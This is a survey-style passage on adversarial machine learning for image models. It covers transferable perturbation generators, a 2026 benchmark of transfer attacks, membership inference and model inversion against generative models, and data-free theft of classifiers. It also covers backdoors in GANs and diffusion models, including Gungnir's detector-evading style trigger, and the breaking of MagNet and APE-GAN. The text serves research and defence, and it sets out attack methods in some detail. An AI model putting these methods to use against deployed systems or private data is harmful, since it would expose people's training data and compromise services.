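
Naseer and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, changed the loss used to train the generator. Ordinary cross-entropy uses only the classifier's scores for the altered image. Their relativistic loss first subtracts the scores for the clean image, and the generator maximises the cross-entropy of the difference. Suppose a classifier scores a clean picture 8 for "bus", 2 for "car" and 1 for "boat", and the generator is still too weak to change these scores. Ordinary cross-entropy converts them to a 99.7% probability of "bus", and its gradient on the bus score is only about 0.003. With the relativistic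 loss, all three differences are zero, so each class is equally likely and the gradient is 0.67. The generator therefore gets a strong training signal from images that the classifier labels with high confidence.

In one test, Naseer and colleagues trained a generator on paintings against ResNet-152 and applied it to ImageNet photographs. The relativistic loss raised the fooling rate from 79.2% to 87.0% on VGG-16 and from 66.5% to 75.2% on DenseNet-121. They also reported fooling rates of about 99% for generators trained without photographs. At a perturbation budget of 10, rates that high came from generators tested on the classifier they were trained against or a closely related one. A generator trained on paintings against VGG-16 fooled VGG-19 on 99.0% of images but ResNet-152 on only 47.9%.

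In their hardest test, they also trained the generators without an ImageNet classifier. They used ChexNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, and then tested the generators' perturbations on photograph classifiers. The baseline was random noise of the same size.

| Fooling rate | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 10: random noise | 23.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% |
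| Budget 10: trained on X-rays | 40.8% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| Budget 10: trained on comics | 48.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |
| Budget 32: random noise | 61.1% | 47.2% | 39.9% |
| Budget 32: trained on X-rays | 88.1% | 62.2% | 59.5% |
| Budget 32: trained on comics | 87.9% | 71.9% | 71.9% |

At a perturbation budget of 10, the X-ray generator beat noise by less than four percentage points on two of the three victim models. At a budget of 32, the gains were larger, but noise alone also did more damage.

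With an ImageNet surrogate, the generators beat the iterative attacks of 2019. When the surrogate was Inception-v3 and the perturbation budget was 16, the best iterative attack in the comparison fooled three other ordinary classifiers on 59% to 75% of images, while the generator trained on paintings fooled them on 99% to 100%. The generator fooled three adversarially trained classifiers on only 65% to 75% of images, but blurring its output raised this to between 76% and 85%. Longer training improved transfer to ordinary networks but weakened it against adversarially trained ones.

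### Attacking features instead of labels

Losses based on a classifier's final scores tie the generator to that classifier's own classes and decision boundaries. Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, ignored the scores and maximised

‖f_l(x) − f_l(x̂)‖²

where x̂ is the altered image and f_l is the output of a layer l in the middle of the network. They chose the layer by looking at what the filters of different networks respond to. Filters near the input detect edges and colours, and disturbing them takes large perturbations. Filters near the output respond to whole objects and differ from one network and task to another. Those in the middle respond to textures, and look similar across architectures and datasets.

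They trained generators on ImageNet against each of five classifiers and tested them on the other four, with a perturbation budget of 10. The average fooling rate was 73.5% for GAP, 76.5% for the relativistic loss and 86.8% for the feature loss. When they trained on comics instead, the same averages work out at 71.3%, 75.8% and 88.6%, so photographs were not necessary. All three methods stopped improving at around 5,000 training images. X-rays were again a poor substitute, and every method's fooling rate fell sharply, though the feature loss beat the other two by about 22 points.

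Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, reversed the direction of the transfer, using ImageNet to attack classifiers in other domains. An attacker can easily get ImageNet and classifiers trained on it, but may know nothing about the target classifier, such as one for bird species or car models, and can't query it. The researchers trained their generator on ImageNet to lower the cosine similarity between the middle-layer features of the clean and altered images. Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of the features, so making them uniformly stronger doesn't lower it.

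Two optional additions deal with differences between datasets. One randomly shifts and rescales pixel values during training to imitate unfamiliar data, since brightness varies about twice as much in ImageNet pictures, for example, as in SVHN house numbers. The other averages all the feature maps in the layer. A single map may respond to the background of an unfamiliar picture, but the average tends to highlight the object, and the loss gives those positions more weight. Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement over earlier attacks of up to 7.71% on coarse tasks such as CIFAR-10 and up to 25.91% on fine-grained ones (birds, cars and aircraft).

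### Aiming at a chosen class

Transfer is much harder when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Disturbing an image's features is enough to make an unknown network misclassify it, but does not control which label the network outputs. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer et al., 2021) therefore uses example images of the target class to train the generator. Its method, TTP, trains the generator to make the features of altered images, and of randomly transformed copies, match the distribution of features from these examples. It needs only the images, not class labels. The paper reports that a generator trained against VGG-19 made a WideResNet output the target class for 32.63% of ImageNet images, four times the rate of the best earlier generator and sixteen times that of iterative attacks.

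A later method, M3D, starts from a bound on how badly a targeted attack can transfer. It depends on the attack's error on the surrogates and on the largest disagreement between models. M3D therefore trains its generator against two classifiers to minimise both their error on the target label and the difference between their outputs, which makes the generator less likely to rely on features specific to either classifier.

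### The 2026 benchmark

Each of these papers used its own victim models, perturbation budgets and comparison methods. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, February 2026) tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. The tests used 1,000 ImageNet-type images, an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and, unless stated otherwise, ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. The victims were four convolutional networks (including ResNet-50 itself), four vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) and five defences. An untargeted attack succeeded if the victim gave any wrong label, and a targeted attack succeeded if the victim gave the attacker's chosen label.

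The table compares the two best generators with some iterative attacks. I-FGSM is essentially PGD without the random start. MEF looks for perturbations that still work when slightly altered, OPS applies many random transformations while computing gradients, and DRA first retrains the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of the data. ViT is the standard vision transformer, and DiffPure is a defence that cleans the input with a diffusion model.

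| Untargeted attack | ViT | Adversarially trained network | DiffPure | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 7.5% | 39.7% | 8.7% | 27.7% |
| MEF | 68.4% | 47.6% | 44.3% | 77.5% |
| DRA | 75.3% | 70.8% | 75.3% | 86.4% |
| OPS | 90.6% | 60.9% | 88.9% | 91.2% |
| Generator, relativistic loss | 38.3% | 42.1% | 32.5% | 69.6% |
| Generator, feature loss | 53.5% | 41.1% | 26.0% | 75.1% |

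Generators no longer lead as they did in 2019. Nakka and Salzmann's generator still matches OPS on convolutional networks, with at least 98.4% on all four, but it does worse than OPS on ViT and on most of the defences. Nakka and Salzmann attacked middle layers because convolutional networks share them, and ViT may share less with those networks. Their generator did much better on Visformer (98.4%) and Swin (94.1%), two transformers with a more local design. Newer generators have not caught up with OPS. The five other generators in the benchmark averaged between 42.9% and 58.5%, including GE-AdvGAN, a later version of AdvGAN, at 52.2%.

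The column for the adversarially trained network may overstate the attacks' effect. The success rate counts every wrong answer, so much of that 40% may be mistakes that the network makes without any attack. The difference of only 1.4 points between the weak I-FGSM and the best generator supports this reading, as do the targeted results.

| Targeted attack | ViT | Adversarially trained network | DiffPure | Average of all 13 |
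|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTP (generator) | 8.0% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 29.9% |
| M3D (generator) | 32.5% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 46.8% |
| Everywhere (iterative) | 23.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 41.3% |
| L2T (iterative) | 41.5% | 0.2% | 2.9% | 56.6% |
| OPS (iterative) | 13.0% | 45.2% | 39.1% | 37.7% |

Generators are more competitive here. M3D beats Everywhere, which Wang and colleagues single out as the best of the input-transformation attacks designed for targeting. L2T, which learns the most useful image transformations as it runs, does better still, although its inventors designed it for untargeted attacks. Strangely, OPS hits the target more often on the adversarially trained network than on the undefended VGG-16 (19.7%), while the other four attacks hardly ever succeed against that defence. The benchmark's discussion doesn't explain this, and even describes all the attacks in OPS's group as having limited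 effect on defences, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Wang and colleagues warn that unfair comparisons are common in this field. Several newer gradient-based attacks, such as AI-FGTM (36.3% on average) and AdaMSI-FGM (39.9%), score below the older VMI-FGSM (52.7%), which a fair test would have included. Other papers compare input-transformation attacks only with attacks that don't transform the input. Wang and colleagues also caution against ranking different categories of attack against each other, because an attacker can combine them. The tables above make such a comparison, between a generator trained on one fixed surrogate and DRA, which uses a specially retrained surrogate. A fair test would also train the generator against DRA's surrogate.

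### What training costs

The success rates also don't account for computation. In the benchmark, an iterative attack computes 10 gradients per image if untargeted and 300 if targeted. Zhang and colleagues trained each of their generators for one pass over about 1.2 million images, with one gradient computation per image. Training each generator therefore took about as many gradient computations as 120,000 untargeted attacks or 4,000 targeted ones. Baluja and Fischer's ImageNet networks were trained on 6,400 batches of 20 images, equivalent to only 12,800 untargeted attacks.

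These figures leave out the computation needed to run the generator, so they understate the total for generator-based attacks. They also assume one gradient per step, which understates the computation for iterative attacks, since many of the best ones average gradients over several altered copies of the image. With 20 copies, an untargeted attack would need 200 gradients per image, and attacking 6,000 images would take as much computation as training Zhang and colleagues' generator. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report this computation. The number of targets also matters for targeted attacks, because generators like Baluja and Fischer's need separate training for each target class, while an iterative attack can aim at any class without preparation.

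## Private data, stolen models and backdoors, from 2017

A hospital that cannot share its medical images might train a generative model on them and share the model instead. This protects patients only if nobody can work out from the model which images it was trained on. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a given image was in the training set. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a model was trained only on images of people with an eye disease, knowing that a person's image was included reveals their diagnosis. Regulators could use the same attack to show that a company trained a model on data it had no right to use.

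### Membership inference

*LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017) presented the first membership inference attack on generative models. The attack uses the discriminator, which is trained repeatedly on the same real images. If it has memorised them, it gives them higher scores than other real images. An attacker who obtains the discriminator scores every candidate image with it and labels the n highest-scoring images as members of the training set, where n is the size of that set. An attacker with access only to generated images trains a new GAN on them and uses its discriminator in the same way. This second version also works against VAEs.

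The researchers trained GANs on a tenth of a set of 13,233 face photographs, a tenth of CIFAR-10, and the retina scans that showed disease, which were a fifth of a larger set. The table gives the share of the attacker's n choices that were in the training data.

| What the attacker has | Faces | CIFAR-10 | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discriminator | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Generated images and part of the real data | 60% | 58% | 81% |
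| Generated images only | 40% | 37% | 22% |
| Nothing (random guess) | 10% | 10% | 20% |

BEGAN, a GAN whose discriminator is an autoencoder, leaked less. Its discriminator's scores identified only 19% of the CIFAR-10 members. The owner of a GAN can delete the discriminator after training, since generating images doesn't require it, so how much the generator leaks matters more in practice.

Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, measured this without training another network. Their Monte Carlo attack draws a million generated images g₁, …, g_n and computes the share that lie close to the candidate x:

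f(x) = (1/n) · (number of gᵢ with distance(gᵢ, x) ≤ ε)

It measures distance after reducing each image to its 40 main components of variation. It sets ε to the median, over all candidates, of the distance to the nearest generated image, so half the candidates score zero. Ignoring distant images was essential, because a standard density estimate that counts every image did no better than guessing.

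Their second attack works only on VAEs and needs access to the whole model. It encodes x, draws several codes z₁, …, z_n from q(z|x), decodes them, and takes the negative of the average reconstruction error:

f(x) = −(1/n) Σ ‖decoder(zᵢ) − x‖

Hilprecht and colleagues tested both attacks on 100 members and 100 non-members at a time. In the single-image test, the attacker labels the 100 images with the highest scores as members. In the set test, the attacker knows that the images form two groups of 100 and picks the group from the training set. Guessing gives 50% accuracy in both tests. The table shows the accuracy against VAEs trained on different amounts of MNIST.

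| Training images | Monte Carlo, single | Monte Carlo, set | Reconstruction, single | Reconstruction, set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 59.9% | 99.8% | 70.1% | 100% |
| 12,000 | 57.1% | 94.8% | 62.2% | 100% |
| 24,000 | 50.8% | 57.5% | 57.4% | 98.5% |

The set test is much easier because it combines weak evidence from many images. At 60% single-image accuracy, about 60 of the 100 highest-scoring images come from the training group, so choosing the group with the majority is almost always right.

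Against a GAN trained on 6,000 digits, the Monte Carlo attack reached only about 75% in the set test. Hilprecht and colleagues concluded that VAEs overfit more than GANs on the same amount of data. The likely reason is that a VAE's loss rewards it for reproducing each training image, while a GAN's generator never receives a training image and learns about them only through the discriminator. The discriminator therefore seems to hold much of what a GAN memorizes. On CIFAR-10, the discriminator's scores identified individual training images with 97.6% accuracy, while the Monte Carlo attack on the generator's images reached only 51.3%.

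Some images are easy for any generator to reproduce, which misleads attacks based on distance. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-Leaks*, corrected for this with a reference generator trained on other images. With R(x|G) for the closest image to x that the attacker can get from generator G, and L for a distance that combines pixel differences with a measure of perceived similarity, their score is

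L(x, R(x|G_victim)) − L(x, R(x|G_reference))

Low scores indicate members. Suppose a face against a plain wall has a distance of 0.2 under both generators, while a face in a crowd has a distance of 0.5 under the victim and 0.7 under the reference. The first face seems more likely to be a member based on the uncorrected distance, but the corrected scores are 0 and −0.2, which make the second more likely.

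The method for finding R(x|G) depends on the attacker's access to the generator. An attacker who has only a collection of generated images takes the one nearest to x. An attacker who can choose the latent codes searches for the best code, and one who also has the generator's weights can use gradients to search. Chen and colleagues measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random member gets a better score than a random non-member. With up to 512 training faces, the AUC exceeded 0.95 for two GANs even when the attacker had only generated images. The AUC fell as the training set grew, though the attack with gradients still did better than guessing at 20,000 faces. Leakage was worse when the training set contained every photograph of the chosen people instead of a random selection.

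Chen and colleagues warn that a GAN trained on fewer than about 10,000 images is very likely to leak which images were in its training set, and many medical datasets are that small. More data doesn't help if an attacker obtains the discriminator. Hayes and colleagues' attack on it was almost 100% accurate at every training-set size they tried.

Recent work has moved on to diffusion models. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) presents a way to test whether a single image or a whole dataset was used in training, without knowledge of the model's internals. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) alters the text prompt as well as the image, and examines how the model removes noise for signs that the image was in the training data.

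### Differential privacy and image quality

Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, is an easy defence to add. When Hilprecht and colleagues kept only half the neurons active at each step instead of 90%, the reconstruction attack's single-image accuracy fell from 70.1% to 53.8%. The attack's set accuracy was still 86%, and the VAE's images became blurrier.

Differential privacy gives a guarantee against every membership attack. Take two training sets D and D′ that differ in one image. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any set S of possible resulting models,

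P(model from D is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(model from D′ is in S) + δ

A small ε means that no single image can change the result much. If an image is equally likely beforehand to be in the training set or not, and δ is negligible, an attacker can guess which is true at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time. This limit is 73% for ε = 1 but 99.995% for ε = 10, which guarantees almost no privacy.

The usual private training method limits the size of each image's gradient, then adds random noise to the batch's combined gradient. In a GAN, only the discriminator needs this treatment. The generator learns about the data only through the discriminator, so the same privacy guarantee covers it.

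Early results on image quality were poor. Hayes and colleagues found that their discriminator attack did no better than guessing against a private GAN with ε = 1.5, but any ε below 10 gave very bad images. At ε = 28.3, the attack worked again, with 85% accuracy. Chen and colleagues chose the largest amount of noise that still gave good faces, which put ε above 10 billion and made the formal privacy guarantee worthless. The noise weakened their attack and only slightly reduced image quality (the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, rose from 14.9 to 15.6), but training took ten times as long.

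In *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*, Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025) compared private GANs with private diffusion models on MNIST. The private GANs in the table adjust how often they update the discriminator, which cuts the FID by about half or more. Guessing gives an attack accuracy of 50%.

| ε | GAN: attack accuracy | GAN: FID | Diffusion: attack accuracy | Diffusion: FID |
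|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 74% | 5.1 | 79% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 51% | 18.6 | 58% | 14.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 34.1 | 57% | 30.2 |
| 1 | 51% | 73.2 | 55% | 72.9 |

Even a privacy budget of 10, which guarantees almost nothing, stopped this attack on GANs, but it more than tripled the FID on simple digits. Sebag and colleagues argue that GANs are inherently safer than diffusion models, whose loss puts heavy weight on images with little noise and so makes them more sensitive to each image. However, their proof only gives diffusion models a higher upper bound on leakage, which doesn't establish that they leak more. They also used a strong likelihood-ratio attack on the diffusion models but a simpler attack on the GANs' discriminator scores, which may account for part of the gap.

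### Reconstructing faces from a classifier

Membership inference requires the attacker to have the image already, but other attacks try to produce it. In collaborative learning, several participants train a shared classifier by exchanging model parameters while keeping their images on their own devices. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) showed that a malicious participant can train a GAN against the shared classifier to generate images resembling another participant's data. The attacker can also influence the training so that the victim reveals more detail.

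Hayes and colleagues pointed out that the evidence for this attack came from MNIST and a set of only 400 greyscale face photographs. All the 3s in MNIST look much alike, so a generated 3 will resemble the victim's 3s even if the attacker has not recovered any particular one.

Model inversion applies a similar idea to a finished classifier. The attacker has a face recognition network and a name from its list, and wants to know what that person looks like. Searching for pixels that the network assigns to the name tends to give meaningless patterns. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, restricted the search to the range of a generator. They first trained a Wasserstein GAN on public photographs of other people. To make the generator useful for the search, they added a term that rewards it when different codes give images with different features in the target network. They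 then looked for the code z that minimises

−D(G(z)) − λ log C(G(z))

where C is the probability that the target network assigns to the chosen person. The first term is the prior loss, which is low when the discriminator finds the face realistic. The second is the identity loss. With λ = 100, as in their experiments, raising C from 1% to 90% lowers the identity loss from about 460 to 11. The search takes 1,500 gradient steps from each of five random starting codes, and the attacker keeps the result with the lowest identity loss.

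Zhang and colleagues reported that this improved identification accuracy by about 75% over earlier work. They also proved that a classifier is more vulnerable to inversion when it relies more on sensitive features to predict the label, provided the attacker knows roughly how those features are distributed. Differential privacy did little to stop the attack, because it hides whether one photograph was in the training set, but a face recognition network has to learn what a person looks like across all their photographs. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), stricter privacy settings did not change how well the attack recovered data in the MNIST tests.

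Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, searched for a distribution of codes instead of a single code, so that the results show the variety within a class. They reported more accurate, realistic and diverse images for faces and chest X-rays.

Both methods need a GAN trained on suitable public data. Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, reduced the work the attack requires by using a ready-made high-resolution GAN that the attacker can download and reuse against different classifiers. The attack samples codes, optimises them and selects the best results. It also applies random transformations to the images, partly to avoid "fooling images" that score highly on the classifier without showing the person. The attack is still a standard test in 2026. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) uses it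 alongside a successor, IF-GMI, which optimises the generator's intermediate features as well as the code.

### Do the recovered faces show the right person?

To measure how often model inversion succeeds, researchers usually train a second classifier on the same private photographs and check whether it identifies the reconstructed face as the intended person. Zhang and colleagues introduced this measure. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) argues that it counts many failures as successes. Model inversion changes an image until a classifier gives it a chosen label, which is also how an attacker makes an adversarial example. The resulting image may contain patterns that the classifier associates with the person but that look nothing like them, and these patterns often lead a second classifier trained on the same data to give the same label.

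They replaced the second classifier with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text. They gave it each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target and asked whether they showed the same person. On real photographs, it answered "yes" for 94% of matching pairs and 4% of non-matching ones. The first three rows below are attacks on a ResNet-18 classifier trained on FaceScrub, and the last two are on a VGG-16 classifier trained on CelebA.

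| Attack | Images used to train the GAN | Success, usual measure | Success, Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play | Public face photographs (FFHQ) | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI | Public face photographs (FFHQ) | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI | Faces in artworks (MetFaces) | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLG-MI | Public face photographs (FFHQ) | 88.7% | 48.5% |

In the first row, the second classifier accepted 95% of the reconstructions that Gemini marked correct and 90% of those it marked wrong, so it barely distinguished between them. Ho and colleagues also tested it on real photographs of strangers labelled with random names from the dataset, and it accepted fewer than 1%. Since the classifier doesn't accept just any face, the failed reconstructions must contain something that causes it to misclassify them. The random transformations in Plug & Play evidently don't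 prevent this.

The attacks do recover some information, since a 28% success rate is far above Gemini's 4% error rate on strangers. But no setup that Ho and colleagues list exceeded 80%, and the success rate depends heavily on how closely the attacker's public images resemble the private ones, as the two PLG-MI rows show. A successfully reconstructed face also shows only that the classifier reveals what a person looks like, and doesn't reproduce a particular training photograph.

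The faulty measure also affects claims about defences. Some defences penalise a classifier for retaining information about its inputs, and others change how it learns, for instance through transfer learning or different label smoothing. Nearly all studies of these defences used the same kind of second classifier. Switching the target from ResNet-18 to another architecture, MaxViT, made the Plug & Play attack 11.9 points less successful by that measure, but 1.8 points more successful by Gemini's judgement.

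### Copying a classifier without its data

An attacker can also use a generator to steal the classifier itself. Many companies sell access to a model that returns predictions for customers' images. An attacker who collects enough predictions can train a clone, then use it for free or to build transfer attacks against the original. Suitable images to send are hard to find when the company's training data is secret.

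Kariyappa and colleagues (2020), in *MAZE*, trained a generator to make them. The generator and the clone have opposite goals on one quantity:

min over clone, max over generator: E[disagreement(victim(G(z)), clone(G(z)))]

The generator learns to produce images on which the clone and the victim give different predictions. The clone then learns to match the victim on those images, so the generator has to produce new ones. The images do not have to resemble real objects, as long as they expose errors in the clone.

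To train the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement changes with each pixel, but cannot access the victim's gradients. MAZE estimates this by changing an image slightly in a random direction, querying the victim again, and measuring how much the disagreement rises or falls. Repeating this in several directions gives a rough gradient, which the attacker can backpropagate through the generator. Measuring the gradient exactly, one pixel value at a time, would take 3,072 extra queries for a single CIFAR-10 image. Even ten random directions add ten queries per image, so these attacks need a great many queries.

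If the attacker has a few images similar to the private data, a variant called MAZE-PD produces a clone with 97% to 100% of the victim's accuracy and needs 2 to 24 times fewer queries. In 2021, Truong and colleagues developed Data-Free Model Extraction, a related attack that needs no data. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) compares it with two later methods. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the 2021 attack was less than half as accurate after 30 million queries as the newer ones were after 10 million. The paper's own method, MetaDFME, reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 2 million queries and kept improving slowly after that.

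Two million queries cost $3,000 at $1.50 per 1,000, the price that Hayes and colleagues assumed for their own attack. That is affordable, but so many queries from one customer are easy to notice. Returning only the top label instead of probabilities makes the attack harder, because a tiny change to an image rarely changes its label and so gives no gradient. The attack is still possible, however. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes DFMS-HL, a method designed for this case that adds terms to keep the generated images spread across the classes. The survey recommends combining several defences, including altering the outputs, monitoring query patterns and watermarking the model.

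Diffusion models are now replacing GANs here too. *DiMEx* (2026) points out that a generator with random initial weights produces pure noise, so the attacker wastes the first queries. It instead searches the latent space of a pre-trained diffusion model for useful images, with a typical limit of under 100,000 queries. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) sets a limit of 5,000 queries for CIFAR-10. Stable Diffusion generates the images from text prompts, the victim model labels each one once, and training the clone takes ten minutes on one graphics card. At the price above, those queries would cost $7.50. Such attacks are "data-free" only in the sense that the attacker needs none of the victim's data, since Stable Diffusion itself learned from a vast collection of real photographs.

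When Xiao and colleagues built AdvGAN, they found that a clone can match the victim model on ordinary images and still differ from it on adversarial ones. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) credits Jagielski and colleagues (2020) with distinguishing accuracy extraction, which copies the victim's outputs on natural images, from fidelity extraction, which copies them on adversarial images too. An attacker who wants a good surrogate for transfer attacks needs fidelity extraction.

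### Backdoors in downloaded generators

People who download a generator have to trust whoever trained it. Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, studied generators with a backdoor, a hidden function that only the attacker knows how to activate. The attacker trains the generator to produce images that look like a clean generator's when given ordinary random codes, but to output whatever the attacker has chosen when given a secret trigger code.

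Inspecting random samples is unlikely to reveal such a backdoor. Suppose each latent code has 100 coordinates drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the trigger works for any code within 0.5 of a chosen point in every coordinate. Each coordinate falls in that range at most 38% of the time, so a random code activates the backdoor with probability at most 0.38¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴². A defender has a better chance of finding it by examining the network itself or by searching the latent space for outputs the model shouldn't produce. If a face generator can reproduce a traffic sign almost perfectly, something is wrong with it. But that search only works if the defender can guess what the hidden output might be, and it may miss a trigger that works only in a tiny region of the latent space.

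The same threat exists for diffusion models, where the trigger can be a pattern in the initial noise. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of a startup that unknowingly builds a service on a compromised model. The damage could spread to a classifier if someone uses the model to clean the classifier's inputs. Detectors made for classifiers can't be applied directly to diffusion models, because a diffusion model takes noise as input and outputs an image instead of a label.

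*Gungnir* (2025) describes two of the existing backdoor detectors for diffusion models. Elijah tries to reconstruct the trigger and trains a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to tell clean outputs from backdoored ones. T2IShield looks for triggers in text prompts by examining the model's attention maps, which record how strongly each word influences each part of the image. Both target fairly simple triggers. Gungnir's attack is designed to evade detection by using the artistic style of an input image as the trigger.

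A backdoor can also reach a classifier through generated training images. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) studies attacks in which every training image has a correct label, so checking the labels does not reveal the attack. The paper links the attack's success to the model's sensitivity to adversarial perturbations. The attack needs improvement on datasets with many classes, and the paper leaves effective defences to future work.

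## Filtering inputs with autoencoders and GANs, 2017 to 2019

The simplest way to defend a classifier with a generative model is to pass each image through the model first. The trained model outputs a cleaned version of the image, and the classifier receives only that version. The classifier needs no retraining, and a single pass through the model takes little time.

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, trained an autoencoder to turn adversarial MNIST digits back into the originals, which cut a convolutional network's error on such digits from 100% to 2.6%. They then attacked the autoencoder and classifier together as one network. The average distortion needed to fool the system fell from 0.095 for the classifier alone to 0.038 with the filter, so the filter had made the system easier to attack. Gu and Rigazio suggested that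 the autoencoder had more blind spots because it learned nothing about the classification task. In 2017, researchers returned to filters with new ways to resist attacks.

### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, assume that natural images lie on a manifold, a thin surface within the space of all possible images, and that adversarial examples lie off it. An autoencoder trained only on clean images should reproduce images on the manifold well and other images badly. MagNet uses this in two ways:

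- A detector computes the reconstruction error ‖x − AE(x)‖, where AE(x) is the autoencoder's output, and rejects the image if the error exceeds a threshold. On MNIST, each detector's threshold rejected at most 0.1% of clean validation images.
- A reformer replaces every image that passes with its reconstruction, which should remove changes too small to detect.

Reconstruction error misses many adversarial images on CIFAR-10, so Meng and Chen added detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities for an image and its autoencoder reconstruction. A large difference suggests an attack, because reconstruction should hardly affect how the classifier labels a clean image.

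These are plain autoencoders rather than variational ones. The CIFAR-10 version has three small convolutional layers that all work at full resolution, so it doesn't compress the image into a short code.

Meng and Chen tested MagNet with ten attacks computed on the unprotected classifier. Accuracy was above 99% for nine of them on MNIST, and between 76.3% and 100% on CIFAR-10. A rejected adversarial image counted as a success, which is how MagNet could score 100% under one FGSM attack on CIFAR-10 but only 86.8% on clean images, where the classifier alone scored 90.6%.

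The attacker in these tests knew everything about the classifier but nothing about MagNet's parameters. Meng and Chen reported that every adversarial example succeeded when they gave the attack the reformer's weights. They aimed instead to stop a grey-box attacker, who knows the defence's design and training data but not its weights. Borrowing the idea of a secret key from cryptography, they trained several autoencoders with a penalty for resembling one another, and had MagNet pick one at random.

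The MagNet paper tested random selection among eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10, without the detectors. Accuracy was about 0% when the attacker had prepared for the autoencoder in use, above 90% when the attacker had prepared for a different one, and about 81% when MagNet chose at random. The last figure is the average of seven results above 90% and one near 0%. If MagNet chose again for every image, an attacker who submitted the same picture eight times would have a 66% chance, or 1 − (7/8)⁸, of meeting the matching autoencoder at least once. The test did not include attacks designed to fool several autoencoders at once.

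### APE-GAN

MagNet trains only on clean images. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, trained their filter on adversarial ones. Their system is AdvGAN in reverse: the generator G receives an adversarial image x_adv and tries to output the clean original x, while a discriminator D learns to tell its outputs from real clean images. The generator minimises

0.7 · MSE(G(x_adv), x) + 0.3 · (1 − log D(G(x_adv)))

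where MSE is the mean squared difference between pixels. The second term is low when the discriminator takes the output for a clean image. All the training attacks came from FGSM, with one budget per dataset.

The table shows the classifier's error rate without the filter and then with it. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and JSMA makes large changes to a few pixels. The classifiers differ between some rows.

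| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8% → 1.2% | 9.9% → 10.3% | 22.9% → 24.0% |
| FGSM | 96.3% → 2.8% | 77.8% → 26.4% | 72.9% → 40.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner (L2) | 100% → 1.5% | 100% → 30.5% | 99.7% → 26.1% |
| JSMA | 97.8% → 38.6% | 94.1% → 38.3% | 98.7% → 45.0% |

APE-GAN's performance depended on the size of the perturbations it had trained on. Raising the FGSM budget on MNIST from 0.3, the training value, to 0.4 raised the error from 2.8% to 21.0%. Its Carlini–Wagner results look more impressive because it had never trained on that attack, but they are a poor test of the filter because the adversarial examples are so fragile. Shen and colleagues warn that such examples have to be stored as decimal numbers, since rounding to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file seriously degrades them.

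Shen and colleagues called their attacks white-box, but the attacker knew only the classifier and ignored the filter.

### The attack on MagNet and APE-GAN

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, defeated both defences before the end of the year. Their standard attack looks for an image x′ near x that the classifier assigns to a chosen class t, by minimising

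‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

Here ℓ is the same loss as AdvGAN's L_adv, which reaches zero once t has the highest score. A binary search sets the weight c. The attack on APE-GAN differs only in computing ℓ from the classifier's scores for G(x′) instead of x′.

Against MagNet they kept to the grey-box rules. Without access to the defender's 16 autoencoders, they trained 32 of their own and searched for an image that would get past all of them:

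‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ ℓ(Rⱼ(x′)) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

Rⱼ is a reformer, Dⱼ(x′) is a detector's output and τⱼ is its threshold. To help the result transfer to the defender's networks, they required t to lead by a margin of 1. They also made their own detectors stricter, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%. The sum over autoencoders serves much the same purpose as expectation over transformations (EOT), which averages an attack's gradient over a defence's random choices.

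| Defence | Dataset | Attack success rate | Mean L2 change, no defence | Mean L2 change, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
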